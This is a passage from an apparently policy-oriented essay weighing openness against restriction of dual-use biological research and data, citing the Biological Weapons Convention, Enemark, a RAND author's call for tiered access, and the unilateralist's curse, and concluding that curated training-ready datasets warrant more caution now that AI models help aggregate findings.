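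Other countries also have a legitimate claim to the knowledge. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but it also requires them to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of technology for peaceful purposes. Enemark warns that a government that hides its methods may look as if it is building the weapons it claims to fear. Even within rich countries, restrictions would mostly affect the people who now share their data and tools, and could leave more of biology in the hands of companies. Steph Guerra, lead author of a RAND report on AI and biological weapons, told Owens (2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that much of drug companies' data is already proprietary, and that open data and tools, including those from universities, are the greater concern. Guerra wants tiered access for the data most open to misuse.

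The argument from aggregate risk also sets no natural limit on secrecy. Each new paper can combine with every earlier one, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the literature. An official who withheld anything that might complete a dangerous combination would have to withhold more every year, even if nobody had become more dangerous.

History offers some support for publishing against the majority's wishes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, emphasizes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that following their advice to conform might not have improved the past. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars needed encouragement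 to defy authority, whereas modern scientists win prizes for being first. These points are reasonable but don't show that lone publication usually does harm.

Enemark also makes a weaker argument, that a flu pandemic is not irreversible in the way some environmental damage is, because it eventually ends. But the deaths it caused would be permanent, and a published collection cannot be recalled.

Together, these arguments should put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict something. They justify publishing nearly all papers, including many that make reviewers uneasy. They are much less persuasive for a large set of measurements that someone has already joined, labelled and prepared for training, because most honest users could work with it under managed access. Much of the good record of openness also dates from a time when readers had to find and combine the pieces themselves. AI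 models now do a growing part of that work.
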